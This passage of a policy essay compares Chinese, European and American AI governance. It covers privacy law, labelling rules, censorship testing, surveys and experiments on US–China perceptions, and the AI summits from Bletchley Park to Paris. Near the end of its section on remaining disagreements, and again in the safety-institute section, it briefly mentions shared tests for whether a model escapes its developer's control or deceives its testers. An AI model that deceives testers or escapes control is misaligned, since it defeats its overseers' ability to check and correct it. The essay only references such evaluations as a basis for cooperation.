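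The meanings of terms like privacy and fairness also don't divide neatly into East and West. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in ten countries, including Mexico, Kenya, New Zealand, Bangladesh and France. Many described privacy as belonging to groups as well as individuals, and fairness as access to technology more than equal outcomes. The sample is small and includes nobody from China, but it shows that some views people call Chinese are common elsewhere.

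### Privacy from companies and privacy from the state

Privacy is the usual example of a value that divides China from the West. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI frameworks, concludes that the Chinese approach subordinates individual privacy to collective interests. That conclusion is roughly right about the state but mostly wrong about companies.

Chinese law on what companies may do with customers' data is closer to European law than American law is. Since November 2021 China has had a general Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to have a legal basis, often consent, before they use someone's data. The United States has relied instead on separate federal laws for fields such as health and credit, and on a growing number of state laws. Chinese regulators have also been fairly strict with companies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report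 that the police ministry investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for mishandling personal data.

Fung and Etienne write that the Chinese state, by contrast, "retains full access" to personal data. This is slightly overstated, since the 2021 law formally covers government bodies too. But officials need not tell people about data collection if doing so would interfere with official duties, and no independent court or regulator can stop a security agency that goes too far. Fung and Etienne think Chinese citizens readily accept this because they trust the government, but students' support for social credit fell once they learned of its political uses.

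Europe and the United States also disagree about the state's access to personal data. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, and its highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access. *Global AI Ethics* notes that Americans discussing Europe's data law talk about "privacy" while Europeans talk about "data protection", and that Americans often miss the difference in what each side wants from governments and companies. After the second ruling, the United States limited its surveillance of Europeans' data and set up a body to hear their complaints, and a third arrangement began in 2023. The two sides could agree on safeguards because both accepted that someone outside the intelligence agencies should be able to review the agencies' work, a principle Beijing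 doesn't accept.

### One labelling rule in three legal systems

All three powers have decided that people should be able to find out whether AI made a picture or a recording. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require two kinds of label, one that users can see or hear and one hidden in the file's data for software to read. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic.

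The EU's version took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems must mark the text, images, video and audio they generate in a form that machines can detect, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking to AI unless this is obvious, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest, must say so, unless an editor has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden marks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

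Congress has passed no general labelling law, so the closest American equivalent is California's AI Transparency Act.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | September 2025 | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | August 2026, under a 2025 amendment |
| Hidden mark | Required, including for text | Required, including for text | Required for images, video and audio |
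| Visible label | Required for much of what the public could mistake for real | Required for deepfakes and some text | Large providers must offer the option |
| Checks by platforms | Required | Not part of the labelling rule | Large platforms, from 2027 |

One marking system could probably satisfy the American, European and Chinese rules. The rules differ about as much as one would expect from three legislatures working separately, and China's are the strictest.

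Other parts of AI law differ more, and the EU is not always the strictest. Its demanding requirements for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will not apply until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). China already requires many chatbot providers to pass a security assessment before they open to the public, though this includes testing for politically prohibited content.

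### Censorship

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test for this. It lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of those values, and calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 per cent of a second set. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so developers can't simply train a model to avoid politics.

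The same list covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations, which also worry European regulators. Western visitors who praise China's pre-release testing may be describing the same procedure that others condemn as censorship.

Europe and the United States also disagree with each other over speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which the American constitution protects. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, so an American company can still sell the public a chatbot that criticises the president. Chinese companies can't sell the Chinese public a chatbot that criticises Xi Jinping, and translating each side's principles better won't remove that difference.

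### What people choose and what they trust

Governments don't always share their citizens' values. The largest attempt to ask citizens about theirs is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die: passengers or pedestrians, one person or several, the old or the young. The researchers gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

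Some preferences were strong almost everywhere. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. When either the young or the old had to die, people spared the young roughly 75 per cent of the time, 49 percentage points more often than the old.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included China, Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was mostly Latin American. The preference for the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster but did not reverse. The preference for people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three. The clusters differ mostly in degree, and they don't follow political lines, since Japan, an American ally, is grouped with China.

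The experiment is weaker evidence about policy than its size suggests. The participants were volunteers, mostly young, male and college-educated, and they could not choose to treat everyone equally. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in a later study, most people took it. Laws also need not match the participants' answers. Germany belongs to the Western cluster, but its ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that a car must not choose between people based on their age.

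Attitudes to AI in general differ far more. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Online samples in China tend to over-represent educated city dwellers, which probably widens the gap, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

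People can trust AI and still want it regulated. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. Someone may trust AI because they expect the government to control it.

Younas goes further and treats the fear of powerful AI as largely Western. He argues that Confucian, Islamic and Indigenous traditions often see the arrival of a powerful being more as a call to live well than as a threat to survival. He may be right about the traditions, but modern Chinese institutions haven't relied on them. In 2019 the Beijing principles called for research on the risks of superintelligence, and in 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about human survival.

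### One rule with three justifications

If some differences are real, agreement has to be possible despite them. One way is what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on the same rule for different reasons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's example of human rights, which Western thought and Buddhism can both support even though they see the individual's place in the universe very differently.

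An incompletely theorised agreement, an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, requires less consensus, because people settle a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, two judges may agree that a speeding driver should pay for the damage without deciding who is right about the purpose of law. One may reach that view because payment makes drivers careful, and the other because the driver did wrong.

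The hidden mark on AI-generated video fits this description. An agreement could require every major developer to embed one in a common format. A European official could support it because people have a right to know what they are looking at. A Californian legislator might mainly want to protect consumers from fraud, and a Chinese regulator might want to stop rumours that disturb public order. All three could agree to the same text, and an engineer could check whether a company had complied without knowing their reasons.

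The parties' different reasons for marking AI content would matter again when they had to decide what the mark should contain. Suppose an anonymous user makes a satirical video of a national leader. A mark that identifies the AI system serves all three purposes. But a regulator worried about rumours will also want to find the user, and China already requires people to register for online services under their real names. Californian law, by contrast, forbids detection tools from revealing personal data about whoever made the content. So the agreement could require a mark that names the system, but the parties would have to leave out any rule on naming the person.

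The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that such norms risk becoming too "thin", because a rule that each party accepts for its own reasons may end up with no moral content. For example, the United States and China could both accept the G20's phrase "democratic values" and mean opposite things by it. Johnny Søraker, who favours a pragmatic approach, acknowledged a related worry that such agreements would be fragile. He replied, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues agree, that a rule with several independent justifications can be sturdier because it survives when one of them fails.

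Both arguments have force, but they apply to different kinds of rule. A rule like "respect privacy" has little content because each government decides for itself what counts as a breach. A technical rule like "put this mark in the file" also has little moral content, but everyone can tell when a company has broken it. Governments with different values are therefore likely to make more progress with narrow technical rules than with broad declarations, although declarations are much easier to sign.

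Having several justifications for a rule also doesn't help if the strongest parties reject it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing an ethical theory. Its members overcame their philosophical differences, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so no member had to give up a weapon.

Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argued in 2025 that geopolitics is now a bigger obstacle to a global AI ethics than culture. Where moral dialogue fails, he suggests a minimal contract to secure survival and peace, in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes. Such a contract would require almost no shared moral justification. But a government would have little reason to keep its word once it could safely break it, so the parties would depend heavily on verification.

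### The disagreements that remain

The most serious disagreement is about what a state may do to an individual and who can stop it. This disagreement would block a treaty giving people the right to challenge government surveillance in an independent court, because the Chinese Communist Party does not accept courts that can overrule it. It would also block a common standard for what chatbots may say about politics, and probably any broad agreement to let personal data move freely between China and Europe. An international ban on police use of live facial recognition would fail for similar reasons. Europe's own ban has exceptions for serious crimes and terrorist threats.

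Another disagreement is over how closely companies and the armed forces should work together. It would complicate any agreement that treated civilian and military AI separately, because neither the United States nor China could be sure whether the other's developers were doing civilian or military work. This problem is about power and secrecy as much as values, and the American government also buys AI from companies that sell it to the public.

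Much of the cooperation the three powers might want doesn't depend on these questions. A government can warn others about a dangerous fault in an AI system whatever it thinks of free speech. Safety tests are harder to agree on, because Chinese assessors treat political content and dangerous abilities alike as matters of "security". The three powers could still share tests for whether a model helps people build biological weapons or escapes its developer's control, and leave the political questions to each country. Chinese negotiators would have to accept that a model could pass the shared tests and still criticise the Communist Party. That may be easier than it sounds, since China's 2023 rules don't apply to services that are only available abroad.

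## What surveys and experiments show about beliefs on each side

Researchers have to ask people in one country what they believe about people in another, because laws and statements of principle don't show this. Researchers have asked Americans and Chinese about each other for well over a decade, though seldom about AI.

A researcher can call a belief false only by comparing it with a correct answer. There is a correct answer to how many chips a country owns, but no agreed answer to whether that country deserves trust. For a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the other side thinks, the correct answer is whatever the other side reports about itself. The cleanest test would therefore ask Chinese people what they want, ask Americans to guess the results, and then do the same in reverse. Most of the surveys that people cite as proof of misperception don't ask respondents to guess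 the other side's answers.

### Two publics in 2012

The most detailed matched surveys are from 2012. *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey* (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013) describes interviews with 1,004 American adults and 2,597 adults in Chinese cities. The researchers also questioned 305 Americans and 358 Chinese from government, business, universities, the media and military circles.

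*US, China not enemies, report says* (China Daily, 2013) reported that only 26 per cent of Americans trusted China a great deal or a fair amount, and only 13 per cent of Chinese said the same of the United States. But few people saw the other country as an enemy (15 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Chinese), and "competitor" was the most common choice in both countries. Michael Swaine, the report's lead author, told reporters that the findings didn't match what many people assumed about Chinese opinion, which they often judged by the country's more bombastic internet users (SecurityWeek). He may well have been right about what people assumed, but nobody had measured it.

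Clear majorities of Americans believed that the United States takes other countries' interests into account in its foreign policy, and only a minority believed this of China. Strong majorities of Chinese believed that China does and the United States doesn't. At least one public must be too generous to its own government, and possibly both are, but the survey can't show which.

The questions about national character allow a rough check on each side's view of the other, because people also described themselves. The Chinese public's view of Americans was unflattering but close to Americans' view of themselves. Majorities of both publics called Americans aggressive, arrogant and greedy. A majority of the Chinese public also called Americans violent, as did 44 per cent of Americans. A strong majority of Americans said that Americans were nationalistic, compared with 45 per cent of the Chinese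 public.

Among officials, 27 per cent of the Chinese group (about 20 of 75 people) saw the United States as an enemy, while 2 per cent of the American group (one of 54) saw China as one. Swaine and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly, because most of the Chinese officials had retired from provincial or city posts, while the Americans were serving in the national government.

*Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (Carnegie Endowment, 2015), a collection edited by Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard and Mingming Shen of Peking University, whose centre helped run the Chinese surveys, found that people who thought their own nation exceptional did not necessarily think worse of the other one. The contributors concluded that credible reassurance from Washington might work even on Chinese officials with a very high opinion of China. They traced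 Chinese mistrust of the outside world to schooling and the media, and doubted that foreigners could do much about either.

The Diplomat (2025) describes an American survey of more than 1,200 people. Those who followed China through television, radio and newspapers were more hostile to it, and more supportive of technology export controls, than those who got their news online. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for party, education and age. Because people were surveyed only once, the results can't establish whether traditional media make people hostile or hostile people prefer traditional media.

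Experts who discussed the 2012 results at workshops in Beijing and Washington doubted that general trust mattered very much. The assurance game supports their view, because a government's choice in that game depends on *p*, the chance that the other side will show restraint on one particular matter. An official who distrusts China in general could still expect it to keep an agreement that serves China's interests.

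### Three messages about an arms race

The best-known experiment on AI rivalry is older than ChatGPT and the chip controls. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford, and published the results the next year. Everyone read a short statement that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of the participants read nothing else, and the rest read one of three messages:

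- The nationalist message reported that some American military and technology leaders wanted to spend much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning about a third world war.
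- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, but ended with Stephen Hawking, who feared the technology and also thought that, with proper management, it could do good.

Participants then rated two policy statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The tables in GovAI's *Appendix B* yield these averages, leaving out the one person in seven or eight who had no opinion:

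| Message | Invest more in military AI | Work hard to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| War risk | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the GovAI chapter that presents the results, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that the messages had little effect, except that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". On the original scale, the average fell by 0.19 points out of a possible four. The share of people who agreed with more investment fell from 49 to 46 per cent, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent, so the 27% figure does not mean that a quarter of the public changed its mind.

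Even this effect is uncertain. Given the spread of the answers, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.35 points. Testing three messages on two statements also meant six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, there would still be a roughly 9 per cent chance that one of them would be this strong. Another reason for doubt is that the common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but had almost no effect on support for military spending. Perhaps Musk's talk of world war explains the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning.

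The nationalist message did not make people want more military AI, but this doesn't show that the race narrative is harmless. All 2,000 participants, including those who saw no further message, had just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares ways of talking about a race and can't measure the effect of believing there is one.

Its most durable result may be that the two policy answers were almost unrelated. The correlation between them was −0.05, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that support for one policy always goes with opposition to the other. GovAI's *Appendix C* breaks this down by message, and the strongest correlation was only −0.12, among people who had read about the risk of war. Americans who wanted to cooperate with China were about as likely as anyone else to want more military AI. A campaign that persuaded people to favour cooperation might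 therefore not reduce their support for an arms build-up at all.

American polls from 2023 had a similar result. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter regulation, found that 59 per cent supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 71 per cent disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. A president could cite public opinion in support of talks, chip controls or both.

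Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on several AI problems. The average answer was 48 per cent for making AI systems safe and in line with human values, and 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons came in between. All these estimates are below the two-thirds needed to make restraint worthwhile in the assurance game. They are similar to *p* in that game but not identical, because whether the two countries can cooperate also depends on American willingness. No one knows the true chance of cooperation, so we can't tell whether the estimates are accurate. The researchers planned to ask Chinese respondents the same question, which would have shown whether they were as pessimistic as the Americans.

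### Who people think is ahead

Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their sample to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries and the other half to rate China's. In the first group, 46 per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, while 53 per cent of the second group gave China's research one of those ratings. They worried that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions and called for experiments on how people's opinions would change if they were given accurate information.

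The belief is still common. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, while 12 per cent thought the opposite. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Pew asked respondents to compare the two countries directly, but Zhang and Dafoe did not, so the two surveys can't show how much opinion has changed since 2018.

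The question in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) does not define "advanced", so whether the 36 per cent who answered "China" are mistaken depends on what they took the word to mean. If it means the ability of the best models, they are wrong, but by a small margin. Stanford's 2026 report on the state of AI, quoted by Futurism, put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. American private investment was about twenty times China's, at $258.9 billion to $12.4 billion. Someone thinking of factory robots could have had good reasons to answer "China".

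Pew's figures give little support to the idea that Americans want a race because they fear falling behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead, by 43 to 30 per cent, but only 34 per cent of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The difference between women and men was similar. These are comparisons of groups, so the fear could still influence some individuals, and party loyalty probably explains much of the pattern.

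Europeans, too, increasingly see China as the leader in AI. Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), written for Politico, describes an international poll in which people in allied countries were coming to see China as the leading AI power. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and majorities in 11 of them, including France and the United Kingdom, put China first, according to IT Question Answer's *Global Poll Finds China Overtaking the US as Perceived AI Superpower*. Outside the field of AI, a survey of three dozen countries found that people in many of them now view China more positively than the United States (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*). Among Americans, however, only 16 per cent had a favourable opinion of Xi Jinping in YouGov's *U.S.-China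 Relations* (2026).

These polls measure whom Europeans admire and who they think is winning, but not what they think Beijing or Washington wants from an AI agreement. That is the belief that would matter if a European government tried to bring the two together.

### What Chinese students think of a pause

Good surveys of Chinese opinion on AI risk are scarce. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which educate many of the country's future officials and engineers (*Survey*, 2024). Thirty-five per cent of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it.

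American polls the year before had found much more support for a pause, from 51 to 61 per cent depending on the wording. This gives Americans some evidence that China's elite is less worried about AI than the American public, but a third of these students did want to slow down, so it would be wrong to assume that nobody in China does. A Beijing research centre found similar support in a broader Chinese sample, with 27 per cent supporting a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 and another 6 per cent a pause on all large models. The centre also surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields, most of whom did not expect human-level AI before 2050.

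The students also leaned towards international cooperation. Sixty-one per cent disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". This is weaker evidence of support for cooperation than it looks, since someone can think cooperation is necessary for safety but not want to give anything up for it, or blame the other side for the lack of it.

Corvino and Li recruited the students through online forums open only to members of each university, and paid them through their WeChat accounts. The answers were anonymous, but students who had handed over an account name may not have felt anonymous. The researchers were most concerned about the questions on cooperation and government regulation, where the majority's answers matched official policy. The answers on a pause are probably more candid, because the government had no well-known position for students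 to repeat. They are also more than two years old, from before DeepSeek became famous and before the Communist Party's theory journal warned about risks to human survival.

Chinese and American opinions on a pause have been on record since 2024, but data on what each side believes about the other's opinion is still missing. Collecting it would take one more question on each side. American respondents could estimate what share of students at Tsinghua would support a pause, and Chinese respondents could estimate the share of adults in Ohio who would.

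### When researchers correct a belief

If false beliefs block cooperation, correcting them should make people more willing to cooperate. The closest tests of this are experiments on climate, trade, investment and military security. They provide evidence about how corrections work, but their results apply to AI only by analogy.

Climate policy is the most encouraging case. Surveys in the United States and China measured second-order beliefs, or what people think others believe, and found that both ordinary people and elites tended to underestimate how many others accepted climate change and wanted to act on it. When people learned that these views were more common than they had thought, their own support for climate policies rose. This is the logic of the assurance game, but most climate policies don't give a foreign army an advantage, so the fear of being exploited is weaker than it is with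 AI.

Experiments on economic relations with China have had less consistent results. In one, more than six in ten Americans wrongly believed a popular claim about Chinese currency manipulation. A correction changed that belief, but their views on trade policy hardly changed. In another experiment, about 4,000 Americans learned how Chinese imports had affected the American economy, and some changed their choices on trade. This information may have had more effect than a fact about China's central bank because it concerned the participants' own country and its jobs.

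*When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting people's beliefs about the scale of Chinese direct investment in Germany would change their views on economic ties with China. The 2,365 participants, members of a long-running German household panel, were often badly wrong about the scale, and the title suggests that correcting them had little effect. A correction might fail because a German who learns that Chinese companies own much less than she thought may still object to their owning part of a port.

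True information can also reduce support for cooperation. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China, where learning about American trade barriers made people less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same outcome. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. These experiments are probably the most relevant ones for anyone who hopes that better information will calm the dispute over chips, because people in China who learn the facts about American export controls will learn that the US government is trying to hold their country back.

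For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matched experiments in China and the United States that asked people to imagine the other side's point of view instead of giving them facts. Both publics reasoned much as Jervis described. Taking the other side's perspective was a less reliable remedy than scholars had supposed, and it could backfire. For example, someone who thinks hard about how Beijing sees Taiwan may become more alarmed. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American military readers, also warns of the risks of using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperception, although she wants officials to know far more about how Chinese decision-makers think.

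This evidence does not show how long a corrected belief about AI would last. Zhang and Dafoe measured opinions minutes after people read a message, and an effect that small could easily have faded within a week, particularly among people who then watched the news.

### From public opinion to policy

Most of these studies are also limited because the people in them don't negotiate anything. Pew published its finding about China's lead on 23 July 2026. On the same day, President Trump told an audience in Washington, "We're leading China", Seth and Quaggin reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Trump decides whether to sell China chips and what to offer Xi Jinping. If a belief about who is ahead affected American policy that summer, it was his, although many Americans believed the opposite.

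Public opinion can still limit what leaders do. A senator might vote against an agreement they know is sound because voters distrust China. But a survey that finds distrust doesn't show that any senator acted on it. Proving that voters' false beliefs changed a decision would require evidence that it would have gone the other way if voters had been better informed.

Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500. They found a variety of views on China rather than the rigid hawkish consensus often described. About a quarter of those surveyed had noticed professional pressure to sound tougher, and some spoke of "hawkflation". Many feared that others would think them naive or compromised because of their views on China or their ties to it.

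Hawkflation is a problem for the whole theory of correcting misperceptions. If officials exaggerate their hostility to protect their careers, Chinese analysts who read their speeches will overestimate how hostile Washington is, and so will other Americans. Giving the officials better facts about China would not help, because their private beliefs are not the problem. Publishing the views they express anonymously might help.

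Governments also reach their judgements in groups. In a large experiment that Kertzer lists among his research, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. Experiments usually test people individually, so they may overstate how much a correction would change the views of officials who decide as a group.

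The missile gap is a rare case in which historians can trace what a government did after learning that its fears were false. President Kennedy's administration knew the truth by the autumn of 1961 but kept building missiles, and by the later 1960s the American force included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. One explanation is that the mistaken belief had never been the main reason for the programme. Another is that it had been, but by the time the administration learned the truth, nobody wanted to undo the existing contracts, bases and promises to Congress. If the second explanation is right, an early correction would have mattered a great deal.

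### A study that would test the claim

A better study would start with the people who brief and support negotiators in the United States, Europe and China: legislative staff, policy advisers, former officials and, where their governments allow it, serving officials. It would ask about one specific proposal, such as a duty to warn the other governments within 72 hours when an AI system fails dangerously. Participants would say anonymously whether they would support the proposal if the others complied, and whether they would prefer to receive warnings without giving any. They would then guess how participants in the other two places had answered, and receive a small payment for accurate guesses.

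The gap between the guesses and the real answers would measure the participants' misperception. The researchers would next show the real answers to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and equally long but irrelevant figures to the other half. All participants would write a recommendation to an imaginary minister and take part in a mock negotiation with real counterparts from the other side. The researchers would question them again three months later to see whether the correction had lasted.

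In an assurance game, correcting people's beliefs about the other side should change the recommendations of those who prefer joint compliance but had underestimated the other side's willingness to comply. It should not change the recommendations of those who would rather exploit the arrangement or who had guessed correctly. Such a study could refute this prediction. If the second group turned out to be much larger than the first, the barrier to this proposal would be a conflict of interest, and misunderstanding would matter less than hoped.

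Recruiting enough professionals would be difficult. If their opinions varied as much as those of Zhang and Dafoe's participants, a sample of 500, split into two groups, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.29 points on the same scale. The war-risk message shifted public opinion by only 0.19 points, and detecting an effect that small with the same probability would take nearly 1,200 people. Recruiting would be harder in China, where foreign researchers need an approved local partner and serving officials would have little freedom to answer. Retired officials and scholars took part in 2012 and might do so again, but they could differ from the people now in charge.

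The results would still be about advice, which governments often ignore. To see how advice affects decisions, historians would need records of a real negotiation over AI that show what each delegation first believed about the other and whether its instructions changed when it learned more. Governments usually keep such records closed for decades.

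## AI summits from Bletchley Park to the Paris Call

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and China have had several chances to sign the same declaration on AI. Governments rarely publish what their delegations believed during a negotiation, but they publish the declarations they sign. A government that refuses to sign usually gives a reason, which readers can compare with what the text would have required. A joint declaration could matter because so few countries can build advanced AI. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) says an agreement among these three powers might be enough to reduce the main risks.

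| Text | United States | EU | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Absent | Joined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not signed | Three member states only | Not signed | Signed |

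### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak believed that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve every leading AI power.

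China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit and joined 27 other countries and the EU in adopting *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The other countries included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature". They promised to identify shared risks, write their own national policies and support a network of scientific research. They set no limits or deadlines, and each government kept the right to adapt its approach to its "national circumstances".

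Truss was partly right about Chinese policy, as the surveillance of Uyghurs had already shown. But governments often negotiate with countries they distrust, including over nuclear weapons. China's signature didn't prove her wrong, because the declaration required so little of its signatories that a Chinese government with no intention of cooperating would probably have signed it.

The second day was more selective. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities but was not part of the agreement,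 which suggests that the governments did not see its interests as aligned with theirs.

This exclusion need not have come from a false belief about China. A test of whether a model can help an attacker break into a power grid also shows how to use the model to do so. A British official could believe that China was sincerely worried about AI and still not want Chinese officials to see the results of such a test.

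### Why the safety institutes left China out

The Bletchley testing group became the core of a lasting network. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November.

China had no such institute at the time, so there was a practical as well as a political reason to leave it out. The practical reason weakened in February 2025, when Chinese researchers launched their own association during the week of the Paris summit. The Wire China reported that they released a framework for cooperation at the same event, but the network did not admit them. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke thought the exclusion had made international cooperation less likely.

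Another objection is that Chinese researchers may not be independent. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by a recent international relations graduate, two of the Chinese association's members are agencies with direct government ties, so Western researchers can't be sure whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view. This is a fair concern about joint research, but a weaker reason to exclude China from a network of government institutes, whose members all work for their governments.

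The network could have admitted China to part of its work. Its members could share methods for measuring whether a model deceives its testers without sharing the results of tests on American models. Excluding China completely may therefore have given up more cooperation than security required, but no one has published evidence of what the Chinese institutions would have contributed.

The network and two of its member institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own that June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. China Focus interprets the new American wording as a turn from shared risk to competitive advantage. The names alone are weak evidence for this, since institutes can run the same tests under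 a new name.

### Two refusals in Paris

France and India chaired the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed its closing statement, including China, India, Japan, Canada, Germany and the EU, but the United States and Britain refused. The signers wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and sustainable for people and the planet. They also called for "avoiding market concentration" and for more coordination of international governance.

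Vice President JD Vance gave the likely American reasons in his speech to the summit. He said that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned Europeans against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, clearly referring to China. His colleague Kratsios (2026) later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

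The American refusal looks like a deliberate choice. American companies dominate the AI market, so a call to avoid market concentration was aimed largely at them, and the administration did not want to endorse it. Vance may have been wrong that safety rules would kill the industry, but that belief was about economics, and a better understanding of France or China would not have corrected it.

Britain stated almost the opposite reason. A government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar complaint, calling the summit a missed opportunity. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Its later conduct supports the denial, since in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which deals with cyberattacks, weapons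 and loss of control, even though the United States did not.

China's signature in Paris is no easier to interpret than the one at Bletchley Park. The statement's phrase about market concentration suited China, whose companies were trying to catch up, and the statement placed no obligations on it.

### The American charge that European rules target American companies

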